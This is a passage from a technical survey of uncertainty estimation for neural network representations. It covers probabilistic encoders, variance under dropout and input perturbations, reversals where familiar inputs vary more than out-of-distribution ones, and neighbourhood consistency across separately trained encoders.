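This loss averages over the samples before taking the logarithm, so it rewards hedging directly. In the example of 17 and 47, averaging first would give the hedging encoder a match probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, compared with a loss of 1.20 for an encoder that always chooses 17.

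Kirchhof and colleagues prove that an encoder that minimises this loss recovers the correct mean directions, up to a rotation of the whole space, and the correct concentrations. The proof assumes that the hidden vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, that the true distributions have the same shape as the learned ones, and that the number of dissimilar examples goes to infinity. It covers only inputs that the process behind the training data can produce, which excludes OOD inputs.

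In simulations, the concentrations learned with MCInfoNCE had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true ones. For less ambiguous inputs, the correlation fell to 0.64 and the encoder was overconfident, partly because a finite number of samples gives a biased estimate of the loss. The concentrations from hedged embeddings had a correlation of −0.02 with the true ones. An older loss, the expected likelihood kernel, reached 0.92, better than MCInfoNCE, although it has no such proof.

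The simulations were a poor guide to which loss works best on real photographs. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, uncertainty from MCInfoNCE had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the disagreement between people and 0.68 with how much of the image the researchers had cropped away. Hedged embeddings did about as well, at 0.28 and 0.69, while the expected likelihood kernel reached only 0.14 and 0.51. The cropping results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose when to stop training by the same measure, on separate images.

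The distributions can also show which classes an image might belong to. For one ambiguous CIFAR-10 photograph, the region that should contain the true representation with 95% probability included mostly images of cats, but also some of dogs. The region for a clear photograph was much smaller and included images of only one class.

Training with distributions can help even when nobody uses the variance afterwards. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) shows that a related loss gives clear images more influence on the encoder than uncertain ones, and reports that it improved image search. But learning uncertainty can also interfere with the main task. In a later benchmark for transferable uncertainty, MCInfoNCE did well with a ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, where learning the mean and learning the uncertainty required conflicting changes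 to the shared encoder.

### Captions that fit many images

Models such as CLIP represent each image and caption as a point in a shared space, with captions near the images they describe. A single point suits this task badly because "a train" fits thousands of photographs, while a long description may fit only one. The training data make the problem worse because each caption is usually paired with one image, and all other images count as mismatches, including other photographs of trains.

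Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, trained a model called ProLIP on more than a billion image–caption pairs. It adds one token to each input, and the output for this token gives the logarithms of the variances. The score for an image v and a caption t is a constant plus a multiple of

μᵥ·μₜ − ½(total variance of v + total variance of t)

A high variance therefore lowers an input's score with everything. This lowers the loss for a caption such as "a train", which resembles many images labeled as mismatches in the training data. When the caption is used to search for images, its variance lowers every image's score equally and doesn't affect which comes first, but each image's own variance does. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 scores 0.25, so it ranks below one with a similarity of 0.29 and a variance of 0.06,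 which scores 0.26.

This loss alone often produced variances that did not match human intuition. For example, the caption "photo" did not always get a wide distribution. Chun and colleagues therefore added an inclusion loss, which trains a caption's distribution to contain that of its image, and a partly masked input's distribution to contain that of the original. Captions did become more uncertain than images, but this is weak evidence that the model learned to represent ambiguity on its own, since the new loss directly rewards that result. Short, general captions also had higher variances than long, specific ones, which is more informative. In one collection of about three million captions, "film series" had the highest variance.

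The variance predicted for an image is harder to interpret because it depends on how people write captions. If captions list everything in the picture, a simple image fits more of them and should have higher variance. But if each caption describes a different object, a crowded image should have higher variance. In ProLIP, the images with high variance were mostly single objects on a white background.

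The practical gains were small. With the same amount of training data, ProLIP labelled 67.8% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 67.2% for CLIP. In a version trained for longer, dropping the most uncertain text prompts raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Reweighting the prompts raised it by one point, but required five labelled images per class.

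Other methods leave CLIP unchanged and learn distributions around its representations. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them by dividing captions into ten groups by uncertainty and measuring how often the best-matching image was correct in each group. A good uncertainty score should have a rank correlation of −1 with accuracy. On MS-COCO, which contains everyday photographs, ProbVLM and AsymVLM had correlations between −0.98 and −1.00. But on a set of flower images, where one caption can fit many images, the two versions of AsymVLM had correlations of 0.31 and 0.66, so searches with more uncertain captions tended to be correct more often. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the correlations on the flower images were about −0.95 and −0.98.

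Nautiyal and colleagues suggest that a distribution with a single peak describes such captions poorly. Their method learns which images are likely for a given caption and measures how much the caption narrows the choice compared with images in general. It reached −0.98 on the flowers with CLIP and about −0.99 with SigLIP. It was the only method for which higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy in all 16 tests, though ProbVLM and AsymVLM were usually slightly better on everyday photographs.

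### Unfamiliar inputs

The variance is an output of a trained network, like a class score, and training only makes it sensible for inputs like those in the training data. Feature collapse can also cause an unfamiliar input to get a small variance. For example, if a network trained without dogs maps a picture of a dog to the same features as a clear picture of a cat, it gives both pictures the same small variance.

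The available evidence is consistent with this. In preliminary experiments, Oh and colleagues found that their score detected hidden digits well but was worse at detecting digit combinations missing from the training data. Kirchhof trained a related score that predicts the loss rather than a variance. It rose when images were noisy, blurred or cropped, but its distribution on new datasets was the same as on the training data. Kirchhof considers this an advantage, because generally high scores on new data could hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images.

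Several recent methods therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty separately. *FUSE* (2026) turns CLIP's representations into distributions to capture aleatoric uncertainty and combines them with a second signal for epistemic uncertainty. Nautiyal and colleagues use the density of the representations, which detected OOD images better than ProbVLM's dropout-based score in every test. They acknowledge that their method takes CLIP's representations as given, so any error in a representation carries over to the score.

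The strongest result in favour of probabilistic encoders for OOD detection comes from Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, in *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, using VICReg. This method trains the encoder to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations, and keeps the features varied and uncorrelated so that the encoder cannot map every image to one point. During training, a small second network, the projector, transforms the representation before the loss compares the two versions. They made either the representation or the projector's output random, and added a divergence penalty like the one in the information bottleneck.

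They then tested several scores on six OOD datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes, textures, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROCs. The softmax score comes from a linear classifier trained with labels on the finished representations.

| Score | Ordinary encoder | Random representation | Random projector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
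| Average standard deviation | – | 0.736 | 0.784 |
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean distance | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.796 |
| Nearest neighbour, KL divergence | – | 0.858 | 0.785 |

The paper's main comparison is between the best probabilistic score, 0.858, and a supervised baseline of 0.796. These figures come from different versions of the encoder. The ordinary encoder's softmax score was 0.806, slightly above the baseline. The learned standard deviation alone did worse than the softmax score in both versions.

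The best score measures the KL divergence from the distribution of a nearby training image to that of the new image. A wider distribution for the new image can lower this divergence, which makes the image look more familiar. Suppose a training image has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a single feature, and a new image has a mean of 1. The divergence is 2.0 if the new image also has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.82 if its standard deviation is 1.

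The improvement also depended on the data and the training method. The best score reached an AUROC of 0.97 on house numbers, compared with 0.79 for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100, which is much closer to the training images, it reached 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the softmax score. With Barlow Twins, a similar training method, it averaged 0.813, while the best score that used labels reached 0.812 on an ordinary encoder. In a separate test on ImageNet, making the representation random lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 49.0% to 45.1%.

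Janiak and colleagues show that learned distributions can improve a distance score, at least with VICReg and fairly distant OOD images. Their results give little support for using the variance alone.

### Reliability as a goal of training

Yang, whose *Beyond Predictive Uncertainty* criticises the habit of treating representations as reliable by default, argues that training should make them reliable directly. The proposed encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a covariance Σᵢ for each input i. The loss has three parts:

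- The usual task loss, computed from the means alone.
- A penalty on the size of each covariance, such as the sum of its variances.
- A penalty on disagreement between related inputs, which adds up wᵢⱼ(‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ψ(Σᵢ, Σⱼ)) over all related pairs. Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the relation, and ψ measures how much the two covariances differ.

The relations might come from a graph or from groups of features, and the method allows some of them to be wrong.

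This loss lacks the feature that keeps the variance useful in the information bottleneck. The task loss does not depend on the covariances, the second part falls as they get smaller, and the third falls as they become more alike. If every covariance shrinks to zero, they are all as small and as alike as possible. The loss does not require an ambiguous input to have a larger covariance than a clear one, so that would have to come from a further restriction on the encoder.

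Yang proposes three measures of reliability. Stability is the average squared distance the mean moves in response to noise in the input. Coverage is how often a reference representation falls inside the region that the covariance predicts. With two features and a level of 90%, for example, the region contains all points with a squared Mahalanobis distance of up to 4.61, and about 90% of the references should fall inside it. Robustness is how far the means move when some of the assumed relations change.

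An encoder that maps every input to the same point has perfect stability and robustness but is useless. The disagreement penalty pushes encoders in this direction, since the paper proves that without the task loss the penalty is lowest when all connected inputs have the same representation. Coverage requires a reference representation, which is available in a simulation but not for a real photograph. The paper proves that coverage is correct if the representations follow the predicted Gaussians, but a user would need to test that assumption. The paper reports no coverage figures from its experiments.

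Yang's experiments use only synthetic data, made by drawing hidden vectors from several Gaussian clusters, passing them through a fixed random network and adding noise. Randomly changing 20% of the possible relations between groups of features moved the method's representations by about 0.85, but hardly moved those of a baseline that does not use the relations. This shows that the method uses the relations, but the baseline is better by the robustness measure.

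The classification task was to name the cluster. Yang compared a baseline, a version with uncertainty, a version with relations and a version with both. Accuracy was similar for all four, falling from about 1.0 on clean data to between 0.78 and 0.81 under the strongest noise. The claimed benefit is in selective prediction. At a medium noise level, the version with uncertainty had an error rate just below 4% when it classified every input, and about 1% when it classified only the least uncertain tenth.

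It is unclear how the uncertainty could have produced this improvement. The test uses a single global covariance, so Σᵢ is the same for every input, and so is any score computed from it alone, such as its trace or determinant. With all inputs tied, the AUROC for finding errors is 0.5, and choosing a tenth of the inputs at random would leave the expected error rate at just under 4%.

A global covariance can help rank inputs only when combined with something that differs between them. One possibility is the Mahalanobis distance from each mean to the training data, but an ordinary encoder that outputs one point per input can provide that too. Another is how often noise with this covariance would change the predicted class. If the noise gives the difference between the top two scores a standard deviation of 0.28, an input with a difference of 0.3 would change class in about 14% of samples, and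 one with a difference of 3 almost never would. This ranking comes entirely from the difference between the scores, which softmax confidence already measures. The paper does not give the formula for its score, so the source of the improvement is unknown.

The supporting proof does not settle the matter, because it assumes that an input with a higher uncertainty score never has a lower risk of error. Under this assumption, it shows that the error rate cannot fall as the system answers more inputs. If all the scores are equal, the assumption holds only if all inputs have the same risk, and then abstaining cannot help.

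Yang also argues that the versions without representation uncertainty cannot abstain selectively. But all four versions use a softmax classifier, so they could abstain when its highest probability is low. The paper does not test this, so its experiments do not show whether representation uncertainty can identify errors that softmax confidence misses. A test would need to give each input its own covariance and compare the resulting score with softmax confidence on the same inputs, preferably using real data.

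## Measuring how a representation varies under random changes

A probabilistic encoder predicts the spread of its own representation. With an ordinary network, the user can instead measure a spread by running the same input many times with small random changes and recording how far the representation moves. In several experiments, the representations of familiar inputs moved more than those of unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what one might expect. This is at least partly because familiar inputs tend to have longer representations, which random changes to the weights move further.

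### From repeated passes to a score

The user picks a layer, runs the input T times with a new random draw each time, and records the representations z₁ to z_T. If z̄ is their mean, their covariance is

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (zₜ − z̄)(zₜ − z̄)ᵀ

The simplest summary is the trace of C, the sum of the features' variances. For example, three passes that give (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 4) have a mean of (3, 2) and variances of 1 and 3, so the trace is 4.

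Entropy is another summary. For a Gaussian with d features and covariance matrix C, it is ½ ln((2πe)^d det C), and if the features are uncorrelated, the determinant is the product of their variances. Entropy and the trace can rank inputs differently. An input with variances of 4 and 0.01 has a trace of 4.01 and a determinant of 0.04, while one with variances of 1 and 1 has a trace of 2 and a determinant of 1. The first input is therefore more uncertain by the trace but less uncertain by entropy.

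In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) run an input through the network several times with dropout and compute one number for each layer, the largest distance between any two of the input's representations there. A detector can use these numbers alongside scores computed from the output.

All these estimates are noisy when there are few passes. For a single Gaussian feature and T passes, the standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(T − 1)) times the true variance, which is 47% with 10 passes and 25% with 32. Summing the variances of many features reduces the relative error, unless the features are all strongly correlated.

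### What each kind of randomness measures

Sampling the weights from a posterior shows how far the training data leave the representation undetermined, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty. Unlike the spread of the outputs, the spread of the representation includes changes that have no effect on the head's output, such as those in the 510 directions that leave the probabilities of cat, airplane and truck unchanged. Including these changes could be useful to someone who plans to attach a new head, but it also means a large trace is not necessarily a problem for the current prediction.

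With dropout, the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues expect representations from different passes to remain comparable because the sampled networks stay close to one trained solution. Representations from separately trained networks need further processing before anyone can compute a variance across them.

Random changes to the input, such as cropping an image or shifting its colours, leave the weights fixed. The spread of the resulting representations shows whether the encoder gives similar representations to versions of an image that should mean the same thing. The user has to decide which changes should not matter. Shifting the colours is harmless for telling birds from trucks, but not for telling a crow from a parrot.

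The amount of variation also depends on how the posterior is approximated. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) sampled networks from several approximate posteriors and generated images that strongly activated a chosen part of each network. They then measured how much these images differed in content. Monte Carlo dropout at common rates produced more diverse features than MultiSWAG, a method that fits Gaussians around several separately trained solutions. The greater diversity did not come with better predictions, since a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of places was 51.7% accurate with a dropout rate of 25% and 56.6% accurate with MultiSWAG.

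Feature diversity correlated strongly with output uncertainty, and one example suggests why. Only four of ten sampled networks correctly classified a photograph of a farm. The images generated from the other six contained shapes like farm animals, but the photograph had no animals in it. When the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep from another photograph, all ten networks classified the picture correctly. This method compares the features that networks have learned in general, so it does not give an uncertainty score for a particular input.

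### Familiar inputs can vary more

In *Stochastic Embeddings*, Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues (2025; the first author is a different Nguyen) found that the representations of familiar inputs had a higher variance under random perturbations than those of OOD inputs. This is the clearest evidence against the natural expectation that unfamiliar inputs vary more. A user who treated high variance as a sign of unfamiliarity would therefore tend to reject familiar inputs and accept OOD ones.

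A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let v be the vector of activations that arrives from the previous layer, and let a feature be the weighted sum wᵀv. If each weight has independent noise with variance s², the variance of the feature is

Var[wᵀv] = s² Σᵢ vᵢ² = s²‖v‖²

With s = 0.1, an input whose incoming vector has a length of 10 gets a variance of 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, and one with a length of 5 gets 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The formula does not include the training data, so an unfamiliar input gets a low variance if it activates the network weakly.

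Dropout has a similar effect. If it removes each unit with probability p and scales up the rest by 1/(1 − p), the variance of the feature is

(p/(1 − p)) Σᵢ wᵢ²vᵢ²

Halving all the activations again reduces the variance to a quarter.

Unfamiliar inputs often activate networks weakly, as Dietterich and Guyer found for images from new classes. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) connects the difference in length between representations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to neural collapse, which pushes training representations away from the origin.

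Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues explain their finding with high-dimensional geometry and statistics. The calculation above is more limited, since it covers one linear layer and assumes the difference in length. The researchers also found that familiar and OOD inputs were easier to separate on the unit sphere, where every representation has length 1. Projecting onto the sphere removes differences in length, so the two groups must also differ in direction. The resulting OOD detector was competitive with existing methods.

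### Spread in length and spread in direction

To see what remains after the projection, we can extend the example to a layer with 512 features. In so many dimensions, independent noise has almost the same length on every draw and is nearly perpendicular to the representation, so it mainly changes the representation's direction. The noise has a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6 for the familiar input, where the standard deviation is 1.0 per feature, and about 11.3 for the unfamiliar input, where it is 0.5.

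If the familiar input's average representation has length 100, the noise turns it by about 13 degrees. If the unfamiliar input's representation has length 50, the noise turns it by the same angle, and the difference between the two inputs disappears on the sphere. But training tunes the weights to respond to familiar patterns of activation, so the unfamiliar representation may be less than half as long as the familiar one. At a length of 25, the noise turns it by about 24 degrees, and the unfamiliar input has a lower variance than the familiar one but a greater spread in direction.

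Nguyen, Lu and colleagues had already observed this reversal in 2022. They trained a small network with dropout on handwritten digits and used images of letters from Not-MNIST as unfamiliar inputs. After 10 rounds of training, when test accuracy had levelled off at 98.9%, the last-layer representations of the letters were less spread out than those of the digits by Euclidean distance. After 100 rounds, accuracy was almost the same, but the letters were somewhat more spread out than the digits, with a lot of overlap. Spectral normalisation stopped the result from changing with longer training, but left the letters less spread out than the digits.

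The researchers solved the problem by switching to cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. With this measure, the letters were more spread out than the digits after 10 rounds of training, as expected, and the two groups were easier to separate. Scaling each representation to length 1 before measuring Euclidean distance would work similarly. When the researchers added their scores for each layer to output-based scores, OOD detection improved in image classification, language classification and malware detection.

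Their results also show why a raw variance may not be worth the extra computation. Euclidean spread was related to the length of the logit vector in nearly the same way for digits and letters, so measuring the spread added little information beyond the length, which a single pass without dropout already provides.

The expected order can also return at the output. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), who include most of the researchers behind the 2025 finding, report that predictions for OOD inputs are more sensitive to small changes. They measure sensitivity by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in a model's parameters alters its predicted probabilities. If the parameters are the weights of a softmax head, the trace is

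‖h(x)‖² (1 − Σ_c p_c²)

where p_c is the probability of class c. The first factor is large for long representations, and the second is large for uncertain predictions.

For example, a familiar input with a representation of length 10 and probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 gets a score of 100 × 0.020 = 2.0. An OOD input with a length of 5 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gets 25 × 0.56 = 14. But if the OOD input had the same confident probabilities as the familiar one, it would get only 0.5. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues also discuss limitations of multiplying the two signals, and their final method builds on scores that add them.

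### Random changes to the input

Differences in length cannot explain every reversal. In *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, Ardeshir and Azizan (2022) used encoders that always output vectors of length 1. They trained two versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One learned without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, while the other used labels and learned to do so for all images of the same class. They then altered each test image with the crops, colour changes and other transformations used in training, and measured the trace of the covariance of its representations.

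The table gives the AUROC for detecting three kinds of unfamiliar image. The density comes from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training representations, and the softmax score comes from a linear classifier trained on top of the encoder.

| Encoder | Score | Birds | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | Variance | 0.766 | 0.393 | 0.645 |
| Trained without labels | Density | 0.590 | 0.960 | 0.773 |
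| Trained without labels | Highest softmax probability | 0.745 | 0.918 | 0.858 |
| Trained with labels | Variance | 0.580 | 0.548 | 0.765 |
| Trained with labels | Density | 0.644 | 0.977 | 0.878 |
| Trained with labels | Highest softmax probability | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.900 |

With the encoder trained without labels, variance was the best of the three scores for birds but worse than chance for house numbers. The house number had the lower variance in about 61% of pairs. This may be because a crop of a house number usually shows part of a digit on a plain background, while a crop of a bird photograph may show only leaves or sky. Variance would then reflect how varied the picture is as well as how familiar it is.

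Altered copies were more useful for improving the density score. Ardeshir and Azizan averaged the density over the copies of each image. This raised the average AUROC in all 12 combinations of encoder and datasets, by up to 0.04. For house numbers and the encoder trained with labels, the average AUROC rose from 0.977 to 0.995.

### Combining layers and measuring entropy

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Layerwise Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Okamoto, Suzuki and Matsuo (2020) describe an earlier method that combines the uncertainty of the features at every layer, which they estimate with the reparameterisation trick. They designed it because output confidence is also low for familiar inputs near the boundary between two classes, so a detector that relies on confidence may wrongly reject them. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and Tiny-ImageNet as unfamiliar data, the method raised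 the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.998.

That is an extremely high score for two collections of everyday photographs. Early layers respond to fine details, which can differ between datasets because of resizing or compression. These differences may explain part of the result, although the method could still be useful for detecting a change of camera.

Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, tested entropy as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs to networks that label every pixel of images from a car's cameras. The unfamiliar images came from cameras with dirty lenses. Their network already had a probabilistic encoder, and they added a version of dropout that removes whole regions of a feature map. It removes regions because neighbouring positions hold similar information, so the network can easily fill in a single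 missing one. They ran each image through the network 32 times, drew one representation from each predicted Gaussian and estimated the entropy of the 32 samples. This entropy combines the spread that the encoder learned to predict with the variation caused by dropout.

The entropy values of dirty-lens images had peaks at both very high and very low values, so a single threshold would have missed many of these images. Arnez and colleagues therefore used labelled examples of clean and dirty images to estimate how common each entropy value was in the two groups, and classified new images by Bayes' rule. The AUROC was 0.855 with the entropy of the whole representation, 0.946 with a separate entropy for each feature, and 0.769 with Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that detected 90% of the positive class, the false positive rate was 16% with separate entropies and 50% with Mahalanobis distance.

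These are early results from only 120 validation images, half of them clean. The clean images came from the network's training data, so some of the difference may reflect whether the network was trained on an image. A detector that needs labelled examples of dirty lenses may miss other problems, such as snow or a broken sensor.

### Randomness in the activations

A user can also treat the activations as uncertain and keep the weights fixed instead of sampling them. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GAPA. Each unit of a network computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed activation function, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. GAPA replaces this function with a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function, so the network's predictions stay the same.

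To get the variance, the method first runs the training data through the network and stores the vectors of weighted sums at the chosen layer, usually compressed into a smaller set of representative points. For a new vector z, it finds the 50 nearest stored points and computes

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(z, z) is the variance before any data, the vector k contains the similarities between z and the stored points, the matrix K contains the similarities among those points, and σₙ² is a small constant. With one stored point at distance r from z, a similarity of exp(−r²/2) and a negligible σₙ², the variance is 1 − exp(−r²). It is 0 at the stored point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

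The method then carries the variances forward to the output in a single pass. For a weighted sum, it multiplies each variance by the square of the feature's weight and adds the results, so features with variances of 0.22 and 0.63 and weights of 1.5 and 1 give a variance of 1.5² × 0.22 + 0.63, or about 1.13. At a later activation function, it multiplies the variance by the square of the function's slope. A ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so the variance at that unit becomes zero, even if a slightly different input would have activated it.

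A posterior over the weights describes which other networks would fit the data. GAPA's variance does not reflect real uncertainty about the activation function, because the function's formula is known exactly. The variance works as a distance from the stored training activations, translated into uncertainty about the output. An advantage is that the variance at the chosen layer grows with distance from the data rather than with the length of the vector. But like other distance scores, GAPA cannot detect a dog that the layer places among the training cats.

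In tests on regression, classification, segmentation and language modelling, GAPA matched or outperformed other strong methods for already trained networks in calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025) described a first version in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*. The evidence for that version was weaker, since it beat the Laplace method on at least one of several measures on most datasets.

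### A learned change instead of a random one

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, use a learned change to the features in place of random ones. They insert a small extra network at some layer of a trained model. It takes the features m and outputs altered features m′, and the rest of the model, F, processes both. Training minimises

‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁ − λ‖m − m′‖₁

so the extra network learns to change the features as much as possible while keeping the output the same. The vertical bars with a subscript of 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and λ sets how strongly the loss rewards large changes. The epistemic score for a new input is the change in the output that remains, ‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁.

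Suppose the head has weights (1.5, 1). Adding (2, −3) to the features changes the output by 3 − 3 = 0. For an unfamiliar input, the extra network might add (2, −2), which changes the output by 1. A high uncertainty score can therefore mean that the extra network has failed to keep the output unchanged, as it learned to do on the training data. Xu and Fan describe the score as the model's sensitivity multiplied by the size of the feature change, but the direction of the change matters too, since (2, −3) is larger than (2, −2) yet has no effect on the output.

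The loss also has no lower limit if the head is linear, because the features can move any distance in directions that don't affect the head's output. Xu and Fan start training with an extra network that almost copies the features. This is meant to prevent runaway changes but does not set a bound.

Xu and Fan tested how well the method finds errors in medical image classification. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.829 for Monte Carlo dropout. On another dataset, GLV2, the two were about equal (0.769 and 0.768). The same extra network also produces a score for aleatoric uncertainty, which did better than the epistemic score on GLV2 (0.870) but worse on HAM10000 (0.769). A user would need labelled errors from the task to know which score to trust.

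### When a variance can be trusted

The formula s²‖v‖² assumes that every weight is equally uncertain. A good posterior would leave more uncertainty in weights that the training data did not constrain. If the noise in the weights has covariance S, the variance of a feature is vᵀSv, the same form as for a Bayesian last layer.

For example, suppose a familiar input has activations (10, 0) and an unfamiliar one has activations (3, 4). If both weights have a variance of 0.01, the output variance is 1.0 for the familiar input and only 0.25 for the unfamiliar one. But if the second activation was always zero in training, its weight keeps its prior variance, say 1. The unfamiliar input's output variance is then 3² × 0.01 + 4² × 1 = 16.09, which is higher than the familiar input's, as expected. A better posterior does not help if the unfamiliar input only lacks familiar features, because an input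 with activations (5, 0) still has an output variance of 0.25, lower than the familiar input's.

The sign therefore depends on whether unfamiliar inputs activate new features or only activate familiar ones more weakly. It can also depend on the encoder. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a benchmark of many scores, concludes that the learned feature space largely determines how well OOD detection works. It also reports that the effect of Monte Carlo dropout depends on the number of classes.

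Before using a variance to reject inputs, a user should test it on examples of the changes that are likely to occur and check whether the changed or unchanged inputs get higher values. Reversing the sign does not always help. For the encoder that Ardeshir and Azizan trained without labels, it would raise the AUROC for house numbers from 0.39 to 0.61 but lower it for birds from 0.77 to 0.23. The user can also compare the variance with the length of the representation, which takes only one pass to compute. If both rank the inputs in nearly the same order, the repeated passes add little.

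Variance was more consistent at finding errors on familiar images. In each of four tests by Ardeshir and Azizan, higher variance under input changes was associated with more errors (AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.83). The entropy of a trained classifier's output predicted errors better in every test (AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92). Unlike this entropy, variance can be computed from the encoder alone, without a classifier for the task.

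## Comparing representations across separately trained models

Deep ensembles measure uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs disagree. Representations can't be compared in the same way because separately trained encoders do not share a coordinate system. A better method is to check whether the encoders place an input near the same reference examples. In the main test of this method, agreement about neighbours tracked reliability more consistently than distance, length or feature variance, but the correlations were modest.

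### Different features, same prediction

Suppose two encoders map the same input to the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their heads have weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), respectively. Both networks output 3, so the variance of their predictions is zero even though the total variance of their representations is 0.5.

This happens for every input if the second encoder produces the first encoder's representations rotated by 90 degrees. An input at (2, 1) in the first encoder is then at (−1, 2) in the second, and both networks output 6. A rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles, so it loses no information and the head can undo it. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* that rotating the representations also leaves the course of training unchanged, so two training runs can easily end with different orientations.

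*Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves in Theorem 1 that, for any input and any number A, there are encoders whose representations of that input have a variance of at least A, while the predictions have zero variance for every task, assuming each encoder has the best possible head for the task. The proof uses two encoders related by an invertible matrix B, so that h₁(x) = B h₂(x), chosen so their representations of the input are far apart. If g is the best head for h₁, then applying B and then g is the best head for h₂, because any better head could be combined with the inverse of B to make a better head than g for h₁. The two networks therefore make the same predictions.

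The formal version also requires A to be less than (D/2)², where D is the largest distance between two points in the representation space. If all representations have length 1, D is 2 and the limit is 1, which is also the largest variance that vectors of length 1 can have. Scaling representations to length 1 therefore does not solve the problem. The theorem shows only that such encoders exist, not how often trained encoders differ in this way.

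Feature variance can also be too low. Two encoders might both place a photograph of a fox at (1, 0), where the first encoder places dogs and the second places cats. The variance is zero, but the two heads would probably disagree about the fox.

### A definition of reliability

Since the representation itself has no correct value, Park and colleagues define its reliability by how well it supports a set of tasks, T:

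Reli(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Perfₜ(gₕ,ₜ(h(x)))

Here h is an encoder drawn at random from a group, such as encoders trained the same way from different random seeds, and gₕ,ₜ is the best head for task t on that encoder. Perfₜ measures performance on the input x, for example with the negative Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others).

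Suppose there are three tasks: telling cats from dogs, cats from airplanes, and cats from trucks. For a cat photograph, the average predicted probability of "cat" is 0.6 in the first task and 0.9 in the other two. The Brier scores are 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 for the first task and 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for each of the others. The reliability is the negative of their mean, −0.12. A perfect representation would have a reliability of 0.

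Using the best head for each task keeps errors from a badly trained head out of the definition. But the result depends on the choice of tasks. Computing reliability also requires labels for every task, and the provider of a general-purpose encoder often does not know which tasks its users will apply it to.

### Comparing neighbours

Park and colleagues estimate the reliability of a representation without using any downstream tasks, with a method they call neighbourhood consistency. They run the new input and a shared set of reference examples through every encoder, then find the k reference examples nearest to the input in each representation space. They compare these lists of neighbours across encoders because the coordinates themselves aren't comparable.

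The similarity of two lists is their Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the three nearest neighbours are {a, b, c} in one encoder and {a, b, d} in another, the lists share two examples out of four, so the similarity is 0.5. The score adds up the similarities for all pairs of encoders and divides by the square of the number of encoders. With ten encoders, the highest possible score is 0.45, but this divisor does not affect how the score ranks inputs.

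A rotation leaves every neighbour list unchanged, so it no longer counts as disagreement. Stretching the space can change the lists. Suppose reference example a differs from the input by 1 in the first feature, and b differs by 2 in the second. Example a is nearer, but if another encoder multiplies the first feature by 4, b becomes nearer. A linear head can undo this by dividing the first feature's weight by 4, so the two models may make the same predictions despite having different neighbour lists.

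Researchers used shared examples to connect different spaces before neighbourhood consistency was introduced. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) replaces an input's coordinates with its cosine similarities to a set of anchor examples, so that parts of separately trained networks can work together. Neighbourhood consistency records only which examples are nearest.

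### What a shared neighbour guarantees

Theorem 2 of Park and colleagues explains why a shared neighbour is useful. Suppose one reference example lies within a distance ε of the input in every encoder. Suppose also that no head for the task changes its output by more than L times the distance between two representations. Then

Var(predictions for the input) ≤ (√2·L·ε + σᵣ)²

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the encoders' predictions for the reference example. If the encoders agree about the reference example, and the input is close to it in every space, they must roughly agree about the input too.

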